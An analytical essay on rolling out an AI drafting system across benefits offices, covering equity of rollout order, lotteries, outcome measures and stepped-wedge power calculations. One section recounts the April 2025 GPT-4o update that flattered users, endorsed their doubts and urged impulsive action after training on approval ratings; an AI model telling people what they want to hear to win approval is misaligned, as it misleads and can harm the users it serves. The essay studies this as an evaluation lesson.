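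Under the inverse equity hypothesis of the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues, a health reform designed without equity in mind tends to reach better-off people first and poor people later (*Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*). Inequality therefore grows at first, then shrinks once poor people gain access and the rich have little left to gain. *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2018), which uses 286 national surveys to study births in health facilities, describes a late stage in which only the poorest lag behind.

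The gap matters even if it eventually closes. It can last for years, and someone who needed the service in those years doesn't get them back. New tools also keep arriving, so the same places can repeatedly get them late.

Nobody planned the order in which American hospitals got generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, and hospitals that belonged to a larger system were more likely to have it early. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2024. Generative AI was part of the electronic records at 38.5% of hospitals in a larger system and 16.3% of independent ones. More than two-thirds of the independent hospitals neither had it nor reported plans to get it within a year.

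Adoption then sped up. Across all hospitals, the share with generative AI in their records systems rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, or 77% counting tools that run outside those systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Better-resourced hospitals were still ahead. After allowing for size, location, software supplier and other differences, hospitals in larger systems were 16 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use generative AI, and 24 points more likely to use predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Hospitals with the highest profit margins were also ahead on both, and those in the most deprived areas were about 6 points behind.

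The gap may be narrowing. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a tool that writes up notes from a recorded consultation seems less risky and depends less on well-organised data. The evidence for this narrowing is weak, though, because most of the differences between the two patterns of adoption were not statistically significant.

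Hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI than some that checked less. Everson and colleagues asked whether hospitals tested most or all of their predictive models on their own patients for accuracy and for bias, and whether they monitored them after launch. Among hospitals that already had generative AI or planned to get it within a year, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to have it already than those that did just one. Nearly a third of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three for most of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of machine-learning users that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that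 better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them.

"Ready" can mean able to install a system or able to notice when it does harm. An agency that wants to limit damage should look for the ability to notice harm, and a large computing budget is poor evidence of that.

Whichever meaning the agency chooses, good results in ready places may not hold in the rest. Angus and colleagues stress that an AI tool's effect depends heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting.

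### Starting with the neediest places

In 1998 Peru deliberately reversed the usual order and introduced a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis in young children, in its poorest regions first (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*). These regions had the highest child mortality. They also had few children, which helped because the vaccine was expensive and scarce. With help from international agencies, the health ministry trained health workers and improved the refrigerated supply chain instead of waiting for the regions to become ready. It did much the same for two more vaccines in 2008 and 2009, and required the poor regions to reach a set level of coverage before it extended a vaccine to the whole country.

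In surveys from 2004 to 2009, regions where the share of poor children was 10 percentage points higher had Hib vaccine coverage about 3 points higher. By 2018 to 2022 coverage no longer depended on a region's poverty, because the richer regions had caught up. But children at the rich end of the wealth scale were more likely to have had the vaccine than children at the poor end, by about 13 points in the earlier surveys and 7 points in the later ones. Silva and colleagues found no sign that poorer children were more likely to be vaccinated, even in the regions with the highest early coverage. They did find higher coverage among families in a cash-transfer programme for the very poor than among everyone else, and they recommend choosing households as well as regions.

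The gap between rich and poor children is narrower in Peru than in most low- and middle-income countries, and Silva and colleagues think the strategy is the likely reason. But no similar group of regions started in the ordinary order, so the surveys cannot show whether the strategy is responsible.

The general weakness of starting with the neediest places is that they differ from others in ways that affect the outcome. The first groups in the Guatemalan and Gujarati trials have this weakness too, since Joag and colleagues report that organisers of both trials argued for starting with "needier" places.

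Offices chosen for their need may also improve without help. Suppose the agency measures need by each office's rate of serious errors in period 1, and all 12 offices are equally good, with a true rate of 4%. An office makes 16 serious errors in 400 claims on average, but luck will often move that number by about four in either direction. The three offices with the worst figures will show a rate of a little over 5%, and in the next period they will fall back to about 4% whatever the agency does. If those three offices form wave 1, a useless system will seem to have removed about a fifth of their errors. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The agency can reduce the problem by measuring need some other way, for example by the share of claimants who are behind with their rent.

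### The case for drawing lots

Lotteries are good for evidence, and John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) gives a philosophical argument that they are also fair. Broome distinguishes a claim, which is a duty owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving somebody a good. If one office is close to the trainers' base, the agency has a reason to begin there, but the people it serves have no claim to go first.

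Broome holds that fairness requires an organiser to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. If the good is indivisible and there is not enough for everyone, the organiser can give equal amounts only by giving it to nobody, which would waste it. A lottery at least gives each person an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself.

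A claimant in wave 4 who loses her flat after a wrongful refusal gains nothing from knowing that her office had a one in four chance of being in wave 1. A more modest defence of lotteries does not depend on the value of that chance. The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, so an office manager who is friends with the director has no better odds than anyone else. Prost and colleagues likewise think that a stepped-wedge trial can reassure communities that nobody has been favoured.

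Both arguments work best when claims are about equal. If wrongful refusals at one office often end in eviction, while another office corrects its refusals within a week, an equal lottery ignores a difference that matters. Broome accepts this and thinks fairness favours giving the stronger claim better odds, though he allows that other considerations can outweigh fairness.

Claimants are entitled to a correct decision, but not to the use of an untested AI system, which may or may not make a correct decision more likely. Need is therefore a weak reason for going first while the agency knows little about the system. It becomes a strong reason once the agency is confident that the system helps, but by then there is less reason to run a trial.

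### Lotteries that take account of need

An organiser can give priority to need and still use chance. One method is to sort the offices into bands by need and draw lots within each band. If the agency has six high-need offices and six others, it can draw lots to divide the high-need offices between waves 1 and 2, and the others between waves 3 and 4.

This guarantees that every high-need office starts before any other, but it provides much less evidence than the ordinary lottery. In period 2, the agency can compare three high-need offices that have the system with three that are waiting. In period 4, it can make the same comparison among the other offices. In period 3, all the high-need offices have the system and none of the others do, so the agency cannot make a fair comparison within either band. The ordinary lottery would have allowed a comparison across all 12 offices in each of those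 three periods.

Another method is to give needier offices better odds without guaranteeing them a place. Suppose that four offices are high-need, with an error rate of 6%, and the other eight have a rate of 3%, which gives the agency's average of 4%. The agency draws lots within each group to fill the waves like this:

| | High-need offices | Other offices |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wave 2 | 1 | 2 |
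| Wave 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wave 4 | 0 | 3 |

A high-need office has a one in two chance of starting in wave 1, and any other office has a one in eight chance. High-need offices wait 0.75 periods on average, compared with 1.875 for the rest.

The analysis has to allow for these odds. Suppose the system has no effect and nothing else changes. In period 2, the three offices with the system have an average error rate of (6 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 5%. The nine waiting offices, two of them high-need, average 3.67%. In a simple comparison, the system would appear to raise the error rate by 1.33 percentage points.

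The remedy is to weight each office by one divided by its probability of being in the group where it ended up. The two high-need offices in wave 1 had a probability of 1/2, so each has a weight of 2. The other office had a probability of 1/8, so it has a weight of 8. The average for the offices with the system becomes

(2 × 6 + 2 × 6 + 8 × 3) / (2 + 2 + 8) = 48 / 12 = 4%

Among the waiting offices, the two high-need ones again have a weight of 2 each, and the seven others have a weight of 8/7 each. Their weighted average is also 4%, so the false effect disappears. The agency would get the same answer by comparing offices within each group and then averaging the two results, weighted by group size.

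Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on one office, which now supplies two-thirds of the estimate for offices with the system. If its manager is on sick leave that winter, the result will suffer. Nor can weighting help once all the high-need offices have the system, in period 4, because none are left for comparison. From then on the agency can learn only about the other offices. Before it sets the odds, it should make sure that some high-need offices will wait long enough for it to learn whether the system works for high-need claimants, because those are the people it most wants to help.

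Organisers can also make smaller concessions. In Guatemala, the researchers alternated between the two regions when assigning starting places so that neither would feel neglected, but still drew lots for most of the order.

### Whether people object to random assignment

A fair lottery may still be unpopular. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) presented people with choices from nine areas of life. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director put up posters, others that the director gave doctors badges with the same reminders, and others that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to doctors with one or the other. On average, people rated the experiment less acceptable than either policy. *Researchers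 dismantle research bomb*, an article from Aarhus University, quotes the paper's warning that policymakers who expect such objections may give up on randomised evaluation or do it in secret.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn argue in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that the result is largely a statistical illusion. They imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert and 60% to the experiment, even if nobody dislikes experiments themselves. They say the experiment should therefore be compared with whichever policy each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so the critics used a new sample of 99 people to estimate how ratings of the two policies were related. Across seven scenarios, the experiments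 averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy an estimated 3.44, so the aversion vanished. They considered the other two scenarios flawed. In the infection example, for instance, the director withholds a possibly life-saving reminder from some doctors for no stated reason, which readers could notice only in the version with the experiment.

The original team answered with better data in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). In five studies with 1,955 participants, they had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Many still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies, which the dessert argument cannot explain.

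Researchers then disputed how widely the effect holds. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Nina Mažar and two colleagues repeated one of the original studies and ran six variations on it. The aversion appeared again in the exact repetition, but they concluded from the variations that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the variations had changed too many things at once. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six questions each and may have stopped paying attention. Some of the measures did show the aversion.

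It seems that some people do dislike experiments as such, and that nobody yet knows how common this is outside a few scenarios. A lottery for places in a queue is also milder than the experiments in these scenarios, because everyone is due to get the same thing in the end. In Burkina Faso, researchers introducing community health insurance told villagers that they could not start everywhere at once and had picked the first villages at random. One of the researchers described this explanation to Prost and colleagues, but the villagers may have seen it differently.

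Given this dispute, the agency can ask a sample of claimants what they think of AI drafts, ordinary decisions and the lottery, with a separate question for each. If many object to the drafts, changing how the order is chosen will not satisfy them. If they accept both kinds of decision but dislike the lottery, the agency has to explain why it is using one. Hiding the lottery would probably make matters worse when someone found out.

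### Going first is not always a privilege

Whether an early place is better than a late one depends on how likely the system is to help. Suppose again that it either lowers or raises the rate of serious errors by one percentage point, which is four errors per office in each period. Suppose also that the agency will recognise a harmful system by the end of period 3 and stop using it, and that it will never stop using a helpful one. The table shows the change in serious errors for each wave over periods 2 to 5, where p is the probability that the system helps.

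| | If it helps | If it harms | Average errors prevented, p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 48 fewer | 24 more | 5 | 12 | 34 |
| Wave 2 | 36 fewer | 12 more | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Wave 3 | 24 fewer | no change | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| Wave 4 | 12 fewer | no change | 5 | 6 | 10 |

When the agency is fairly confident (p = 0.8), wave 1 has the best place. At even odds, the first three waves do equally well on average, but wave 1 takes by far the biggest gamble. When the system is more likely to harm than to help, wave 3 has the best place, because it gets the system soon after waves 1 and 2 have shown that it is safe. Wave 4 never has the best place in the table, so its members have a complaint even when those at the front are taking a risk.

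Places that wait may also get a better system. The researchers in Burkina Faso promised villagers that the insurance scheme would run more smoothly by the time it reached them, and they adjusted its organisation and publicity during the rollout. But support can get worse for those who join late. In a Zambian trial that sent teams to improve care in health centres, each team had to keep mentoring the early centres while it trained new ones. One researcher said the teams had "less and less time" for the new centres, though they may also have become better at the work.

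Improving a system during the rollout complicates the evidence, because the early and late places then use slightly different versions. In a British trial of safer prescribing, the researchers could see from the data how each practice was doing and were tempted to adjust the programme. To prevent this, they wrote down beforehand what they would do in each practice at each point. An agency should be less strict about keeping to its plan if an AI system makes dangerous mistakes. It should correct the fault in every office at once, record the date, and accept a less tidy comparison.

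### How the waiting is shared out

Compared with an immediate launch, the staged plan costs 18 office-periods of delay, and these fall very unevenly.

| | Periods each office waits | Office-periods of waiting | Claims decided while waiting | Extra serious errors if the system would have removed one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 12 |
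| Wave 3 | 2 | 6 | 2,400 | 24 |
| Wave 4 | 3 | 9 | 3,600 | 36 |

Wave 4 has a quarter of the offices and does half of the waiting. This is a general feature of the staircase. With k waves of equal size and equal steps, the last wave waits k − 1 periods and all the waves together wait k(k − 1)/2, so the last wave's share is

(k − 1) ÷ [k(k − 1)/2] = 2/k

With k waves, the last wave has 1/k of the offices but bears 2/k of the waiting, which is twice its proportional share however many waves there are.

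If an agency draws lots to decide which offices get a new system first, every office runs the same risk of having to wait. Choosing by readiness leaves the offices with the fewest staff and the oldest computers waiting, and they are likely to wait again for the next system.

The agency can shorten the longest wait by starting waves 3 and 4 together in period 4, if it can find a second team of trainers by then. Total waiting falls from 18 office-periods to 15, and no office waits more than two periods. But the agency loses the comparison in period 4, because all 12 offices then have the system.

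An organization can also spread the burden of waiting over several rollouts. Suppose a quarter of its offices are in the last wave each time. If it draws lots again for the next system, an office has a one in 16 chance of being in the last wave both times. If it reverses the first order, that chance is zero, and the reversed order is still random because the first one was.

### What is owed to people who wait

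People in the waiting offices lose time, and they also serve as the comparison group. Everyone who later benefits from the evidence depends on them, which gives them a claim to something in return, especially if the agency lengthened the wait for the research and not because it was short of trainers.

At a minimum, the agency should give the waiting offices a date, because a promise of "later" is easy to postpone. The promise should be conditional, since an unconditional one would oblige the agency to install a system it had found to be harmful. The agency could tell the offices in wave 4 that the system will arrive at the start of period 5 unless the results are bad, and that they will hear either way by a certain day. It should also set aside the money for the last wave before the first wave starts. Otherwise, a budget cut in period 4 could leave nine offices with a working system and three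 without it.

The agency may also owe the waiting offices better ordinary service, but better service changes the comparison. If the agency sends extra staff to check decisions in the waiting offices and their error rate falls from 4% to 3.5%, the trial no longer compares the AI system with the service that people normally get. A faster appeals process avoids this problem because it corrects wrongful refusals after the agency has counted them, so claimants suffer less while the measured error rate stays the same. The agency should offer faster appeals in the early offices too, since claimants there are exposed to an untested system.

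Trial organisers have kept in touch with waiting sites mostly to stop them dropping out. The British prescribing trial sent newsletters to the practices and paid each of them $560 at the start. A French trial on surgical wards held regular meetings with the staff of wards that had not yet begun. Prost and colleagues report these measures as ways of keeping sites interested. They are decent things to do anyway, but they were aimed at doctors and nurses, and the account mentions no newsletter for patients. In the agency's case, the claimants bear most of the burden of waiting, so they should get updates too.

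The agency should also publish interim results, but the timing is difficult. If it releases figures every month, the waiting offices may demand the system after one lucky month, or their caseworkers may start to imitate what they think the system does. If it releases nothing until the end, people in wave 4 cannot tell whether their wait still has a purpose. A sensible compromise is to publish the results each time the agency decides whether to start the next wave, along with its reasons.

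People who wait should also have some say in the plan, though not by bargaining over places in the queue. Claimants and caseworkers can help decide what counts as need, how much better a needy office's odds should be in the draw, and which mistakes matter most. They can do this before anyone knows the result, when nobody can tailor the rules to suit their own office.

Finally, the agency may withdraw the system before the last offices get it. If the system turned out to be harmful, wave 4 was lucky to avoid it, but the agency still owes its claimants an explanation and another plan for reducing the 4% error rate. If the system worked but cost too much, wave 4 has waited six months for a benefit that other offices had and it will never get. The agency should either find the money for the remaining offices or give up the system everywhere. If it keeps the system only where it is already installed,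 a lottery meant only to set the order of the rollout will have excluded some offices entirely.

### People the rollout never reaches

A start date and a newsletter don't help people who have no start date. Suppose that 5% of claims, or 20 per office every two months, are in a language the system cannot read. Caseworkers in all 12 offices decide these claims without it, even in offices that already have the system, for a total of 240 claims every two months. The waiting offices decide 7,200 claims without the system before their turn comes, and then their wait is over. The number of claims the system cannot read reaches the same total after five years and keeps growing.

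These people can be hard to see in the figures. The agency's records will show that all 12 offices have the system, much as Peru's regional figures showed equal coverage while poorer children were still behind. To find out who is missing, the agency has to record the outcome for each group of claimants, not just for each office.

Claimants whose claims the system cannot handle can still end up worse off. If the agency uses the time AI saves to cut staff, including caseworkers who read their language, these claimants will wait longer than they used to. If it spends that time on their claims instead, they benefit from the system indirectly. The agency owes them at least a service no worse than they had, and it should check this by comparing their waiting times and error rates with those from before the rollout.

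The agency also owes these claimants a decision about whether their exclusion will last. If the supplier can add their language for a modest sum, the agency should ask for it and set a date, and the claimants then become a waiting group like any other. If the language has few speakers and the cost per claim is very high, it may be reasonable not to add it, but the agency should say so publicly and explain why.

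Extending the system too hastily would be a different mistake. The people who speak the language have already gone without the benefit, and they should not also be the first to use an untested version, with no comparison group, just because everyone else's trial is finished. The agency can stage the new version as it did the old one, starting with some offices and comparing them with others that decide claims in the same language without it. With 20 such claims per office in each period, the agency will need a long time to learn much.

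## Choosing what to measure and how many cases are needed

A staged deployment can reveal only the harms that somebody measures. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. Before the release, the company ran automatic tests on the new version and had experienced staff talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the update while the rest kept the old version. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI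 launched the update anyway because users in the test seemed to like it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A bigger A/B test would only have made the company more certain that users liked the update. User approval was an especially poor measure because the update included a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model had been partly trained to win approval. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even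 when the A/B results look good.

### What the agency should count

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that people who test AI systems often choose whatever outcome a digital platform already records. They ask researchers to explain how that outcome relates to people's welfare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar warning about measures such as speed, which AI can improve without making anyone better at the task.

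The benefits agency's software already records how long each decision takes and how often caseworkers accept a draft. Both figures could look good while the system did harm, because a caseworker who approved every draft without reading it would decide quickly and have a perfect acceptance rate.

Counts of successful appeals can mislead too, although they seem closer to what matters. Suppose that an office wrongly refuses 10 of its 400 claims, and that half of those claimants appeal and win. The agency counts five successful appeals. With the AI system, the office wrongly refuses 12 claims, but the refusal letters are so fluent that only 40% of those claimants appeal and win. The agency then counts about 4.8 successful appeals on average, so a rise in wrongful refusals looks like a slight improvement. The count also excludes wrongful payments, because nobody appeals against them.

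A better method is to have experienced caseworkers from elsewhere decide each claim again from the file, without telling them whether the first decision used AI. They should record wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, since a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. Reviewers also miss errors. If they miss a quarter, a true difference of one percentage point will look like 0.75 points, and the trial will need more cases to detect it.

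The agency also needs to hear about harms that it did not think to measure. Complaints from claimants and conversations with caseworkers can reveal these harms, although they can't establish that the system caused them. A trial can't establish that either unless it measures the harm. OpenAI's testers noticed something that didn't show up in the company's metrics. If caseworkers say that the drafts feel wrong, the agency should find out what they mean and start measuring it.

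### How large a change the trial can detect

Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Wilder and Zhou want anyone who tests an AI system to calculate beforehand what size of effect the trial can detect, because a trial that is too small may waste participants' efforts.

The standard calculation for a stepped wedge comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*. Their model describes the error rate in office i during period j as a sum:

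Y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + θX_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the general level of errors. The office effect α_i is how much better or worse office i always is than average, and τ is the standard deviation of these effects across offices. The period effect β_j is the background trend, which all the offices share. X_ij is 1 if office i has the AI system in period j and 0 otherwise, so θ is the treatment effect, which the agency wants to know. The last term, e_ij, is chance variation in a single office and period, with variance σ².

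If the agency knows τ and σ, the variance of its estimate of θ is

Var(θ̂) = Iσ²(σ² + Tτ²) ÷ [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + ITU − TW − IV)τ²]

I is the number of offices and T the number of periods, so I = 12 and T = 5. The other three letters describe the grid:

- U is the number of cells in which an office has the system, which is 30.
- W comes from squaring the number of offices with the system in each period and adding up the squares: 0² + 3² + 6² + 9² + 12² = 270.
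- V comes from squaring the number of periods for which each office has the system and adding up the squares: 3 × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 90.

The chance variation depends on how many claims an office decides. With an error rate of 4% and 400 claims, σ² = 4 × 96 / 400 = 0.96, in squared percentage points. Suppose that the standard deviation between offices, τ, is one percentage point, so that most offices have a long-run error rate between 3% and 5%. Then

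Var(θ̂) = 12 × 0.96 × (0.96 + 5) ÷ (90 × 0.96 + 270 × 1) = 68.7 ÷ 356.4 = 0.193

The square root of this is the standard error, about 0.44 percentage points. For a trial to have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The agency can therefore expect to detect a change of about 1.2 points, such as a rise in serious errors from 4% to 5.2% or a fall to 2.8%.

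That is a large change for 24,000 decisions. Hussey and Hughes describe a similar case, a trial in which 24 county health districts in Washington state were to give patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea medicine to pass on to their sexual partners. With six districts starting at a time and 100 women tested in each district and period, the trial had about 80% power to detect a fall in chlamydia from 5% to 3.2%.

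The agency can now estimate q, the probability that the rollout would reveal a harmful system and lead the agency to withdraw it. If the system adds one percentage point to the error rate and the agency withdraws it whenever the result is statistically significant, q is about 0.62. This exceeds the 0.45 the agency needed to justify the delay when it thought the system 80% likely to help. If the system adds only half a point, as in the first example of the twelve offices, the rollout would detect the harm about one time in five. The agency would need about 73 offices to detect it with 80% power.

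*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%. This sensibly protects against suppliers who announce benefits on weak evidence. But if the agency also required the 0.5% level before acting on harm, q would fall from 0.62 to 0.30. An agency can reasonably require stronger evidence to praise a system than to stop using it.

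### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 1.2 points is somewhat optimistic because the model assumes that the system takes full effect immediately, that the effect lasts, and that it is the same in every office. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) found that a trial usually needs 2.5 to 3 times as many people in each cluster and period if the analysis lets the effect change with exposure time.

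The model also assumes that an office that is worse than average stays worse by the same amount throughout, but real offices can have a bad winter or lose a good supervisor. If each office also varies independently from period to period, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the standard error rises from 0.44 to 0.49 and q falls to 0.54. With a standard deviation of a full point, the standard error is 0.61 and q is 0.38, too low to justify the delay. Checking more claims in the same offices would not reduce this variation, but the agency can look for it in old records before it commits to a trial.

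Having only 12 offices is another weakness. Hussey and Hughes advise caution with the standard methods when there are few clusters and periods, because the theory behind them relies on large numbers. A smaller concern is that the linear model treats the error rate as a smoothly varying quantity, although each decision is either right or wrong. Wang, Wang and Li (2024) proved in *How to achieve model-robust inference in stepped wedge trials with model-based methods?* that such a model can still give a sound estimate for yes-or-no outcomes if it correctly describes how the effect varies over time. Their proof is also for large samples.

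The assumption that most distinguishes a stepped wedge from a parallel trial is that all offices share the same background trend. If their trends differ, the analysis may remove the wrong amount of background change. Hemming and Taljaard consider this risk particularly serious when clusters are few and dissimilar. A parallel trial avoids the problem because it observes both groups over the same dates.

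### When a parallel trial is more precise

The same formula works for a parallel trial. The agency could record a baseline in period 1 and then give the system to six offices for periods 2 to 5. Or it could skip the baseline and compare six offices with the other six for all five periods. Each plan uses 24,000 claims.

| | Standard error, all claims | Detectable change, all claims | Detectable change, a minority with a tenth of claims |
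|---|---|---|---|
| Staged plan | 0.44 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Parallel trial with a baseline | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Parallel trial without a baseline | 0.63 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

(All figures are in percentage points, and the detectable changes are for 80% power.)

For all claims together, the staged plan does best because each office serves partly as its own control. This is valuable when offices differ a lot and have enough claims to distinguish those differences from chance. Hemming and Taljaard give the same rule of thumb, that a stepped wedge tends to need fewer clusters than a parallel trial when the clusters are large and dissimilar.

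If the offices are more alike, with a standard deviation between them below about 0.64 points, the parallel trial with a baseline becomes more precise than the staged plan. Below about 0.49 points, the agency does best to skip the baseline and use all five periods for the comparison.

Statisticians summarise this with the cluster-mean correlation, which is the share of the variation in offices' overall averages that comes from lasting differences between them. In the agency's case it is

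Tτ² ÷ (Tτ² + σ²) = 5 ÷ 5.96 = 0.84

*Statistical efficiency and optimal design for stepped cluster studies* compares several designs and finds that the parallel trial without a baseline does best when this correlation is low and worst when it reaches 1.

The ranking also depends on how much history the agency has. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* notes that a baseline can come from existing records, and using them makes nobody wait. If reviewers check decisions from two more periods before the start, the standard error falls to 0.41 for the staged plan and 0.40 for the parallel trial. The agency can use the extra history to estimate how good each office normally is, which is the information the parallel trial lacked. This works only if the differences between offices have lasted, and decisions from several years ago may be a poor guide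 to an office that has since replaced half its staff.

The agency could also get a more precise estimate by changing the rollout schedule. Thompson, Fielding and colleagues (2017), in *The optimal design of stepped wedge trials with equal allocation to sequences*, show that the standard stepped wedge is inefficient because every cluster is in the same condition for part of the trial. By their formula, the agency should divide its offices into about six groups. One pair would have the system from the first day, another would not get it until the trial ended, and the rest would start in between. This would give a standard error of 0.41 with the same number of claims, but the first pair would have no baseline and the last would wait through all five periods.

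A smaller change is to keep wave 4 waiting through period 5, so that the last period has a comparison group. This lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.42. The benefit can be larger if the effect changes over time. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, simulated a redesign of a trial on 12 hospital wards and found that keeping two to five wards waiting would have reduced the variance by 30% to 42% in an analysis that allows for such changes. For the agency, however, keeping wave 4 waiting means deciding 1,200 more claims without a system that may be helping, for a very small gain in precision in the simple analysis.

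### What the trial can show about a minority

Suppose that recent immigrants make a tenth of the claims, or 40 per office in each period, and that their error rate is also 4%. The chance variation in each cell is then ten times as large, with σ² = 4 × 96 / 40 = 9.6. The staged plan has a standard error of 1.22 points for this group and can detect only changes of about 3.4 points or more. The group's error rate would have to nearly double, from 4% to 7.4%, before the agency could expect to notice. Benefits are even harder to show, because the system would have to remove about six in every seven of the errors on their claims.

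The trial could easily miss a smaller harm. If the system raised the group's error rate from 4% to 6%, a 50% increase, the trial would fail to detect it about five times in eight. The overall error rate might even fall while the group's rises. If the system lowers the error rate by one percentage point for everyone else and raises it by three points for recent immigrants, the overall rate still falls by 0.6 points.

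The parallel designs are more precise for the minority, although the staged plan is more precise for all claims together. With so few minority claims, chance variation outweighs the differences between offices (the cluster-mean correlation falls to 0.34), so observing each office in both conditions helps less. An agency that chooses its design by overall precision may therefore choose the one that is worst at detecting harm to a minority. Using the parallel trial with a baseline instead would lower the smallest detectable change for the minority from 3.4 points to 2.9, while raising it for all claims only from 1.2 to 1.4. An agency with good reason to worry about the minority should probably accept that loss of overall precision.

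Oversampling means checking a larger share of the minority's claims than of other people's. It helps when reviewers' time is the limit. Suppose reviewers have time to check only 100 of the 400 claims in each office and period. A proportional sample would include 10 from recent immigrants, and the smallest change in their error rate that the staged plan could detect would be 6.5 points. If reviewers check all 40 of the group's claims and 60 of the others, the smallest detectable change falls to 3.4 points. The agency must then weight the two groups back to their real shares when it calculates the overall result. That result becomes a little less precise, with the smallest detectable change for all claims rising from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

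Oversampling no longer helps once reviewers are checking every claim from the group, and the agency then needs more time or more offices. To detect a change of 1.2 points among recent immigrants, as it can for all claims, it would need about 92 offices of the same size. A single agency may not be able to get that many, but several agencies that use the same product could plan a joint trial.

Before it sees any results, the agency should also name the groups it will examine. Wilder and Zhou recommend registering such plans in advance, because searching for differences between groups takes a lot of data and often produces false alarms. If the agency tests ten groups at the usual 5% level and the system affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem affected.

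Setting a limit on the harm the agency will tolerate in each group also helps. An ordinary significance test can make a system look safe in a small trial because the trial has little chance of detecting harm. The agency can avoid this by requiring evidence that the harm is below the limit. For example, it could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise in the error rate among recent immigrants to lie below two percentage points.

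In the 12-office trial, a harmless system would pass such a test only about 38% of the time. The standard error is 1.22 points, so even an estimate of exactly no change would have a confidence interval from about −2.4 to +2.4, which crosses the limit. The agency may therefore withhold a good system from the minority if it insists on the limit, or expose them to a bad one if it doesn't. It can at least publish the interval, so that nobody takes "no significant difference" to mean that the system is safe for the minority.

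### Harms too rare to see

Serious errors are common enough to count, but some harms are much rarer and worse. Suppose the AI system occasionally copies a claimant's new address into a letter to a violent former partner, but this never happens in the 12,000 claims that the offices decide with the system during the trial.

If a harm does not occur in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This is because, if the risk in each case is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when np = 3. For the agency, the limit is 3/12,000, or 1 in 4,000.

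This is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of a harm that nobody has observed. The guide also applies the rule to subgroups. Recent immigrants account for 1,200 of the 12,000 claims, so their upper limit is higher, at 1 in 400.

Even these limits depend on somebody noticing the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report with no events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the agency would hear about only half of the misdirected addresses, it has in effect watched 6,000 claims, and the limit becomes 1 in 2,000. If it hears about them only when a claimant complains, it may have learned almost nothing about how often they occur.

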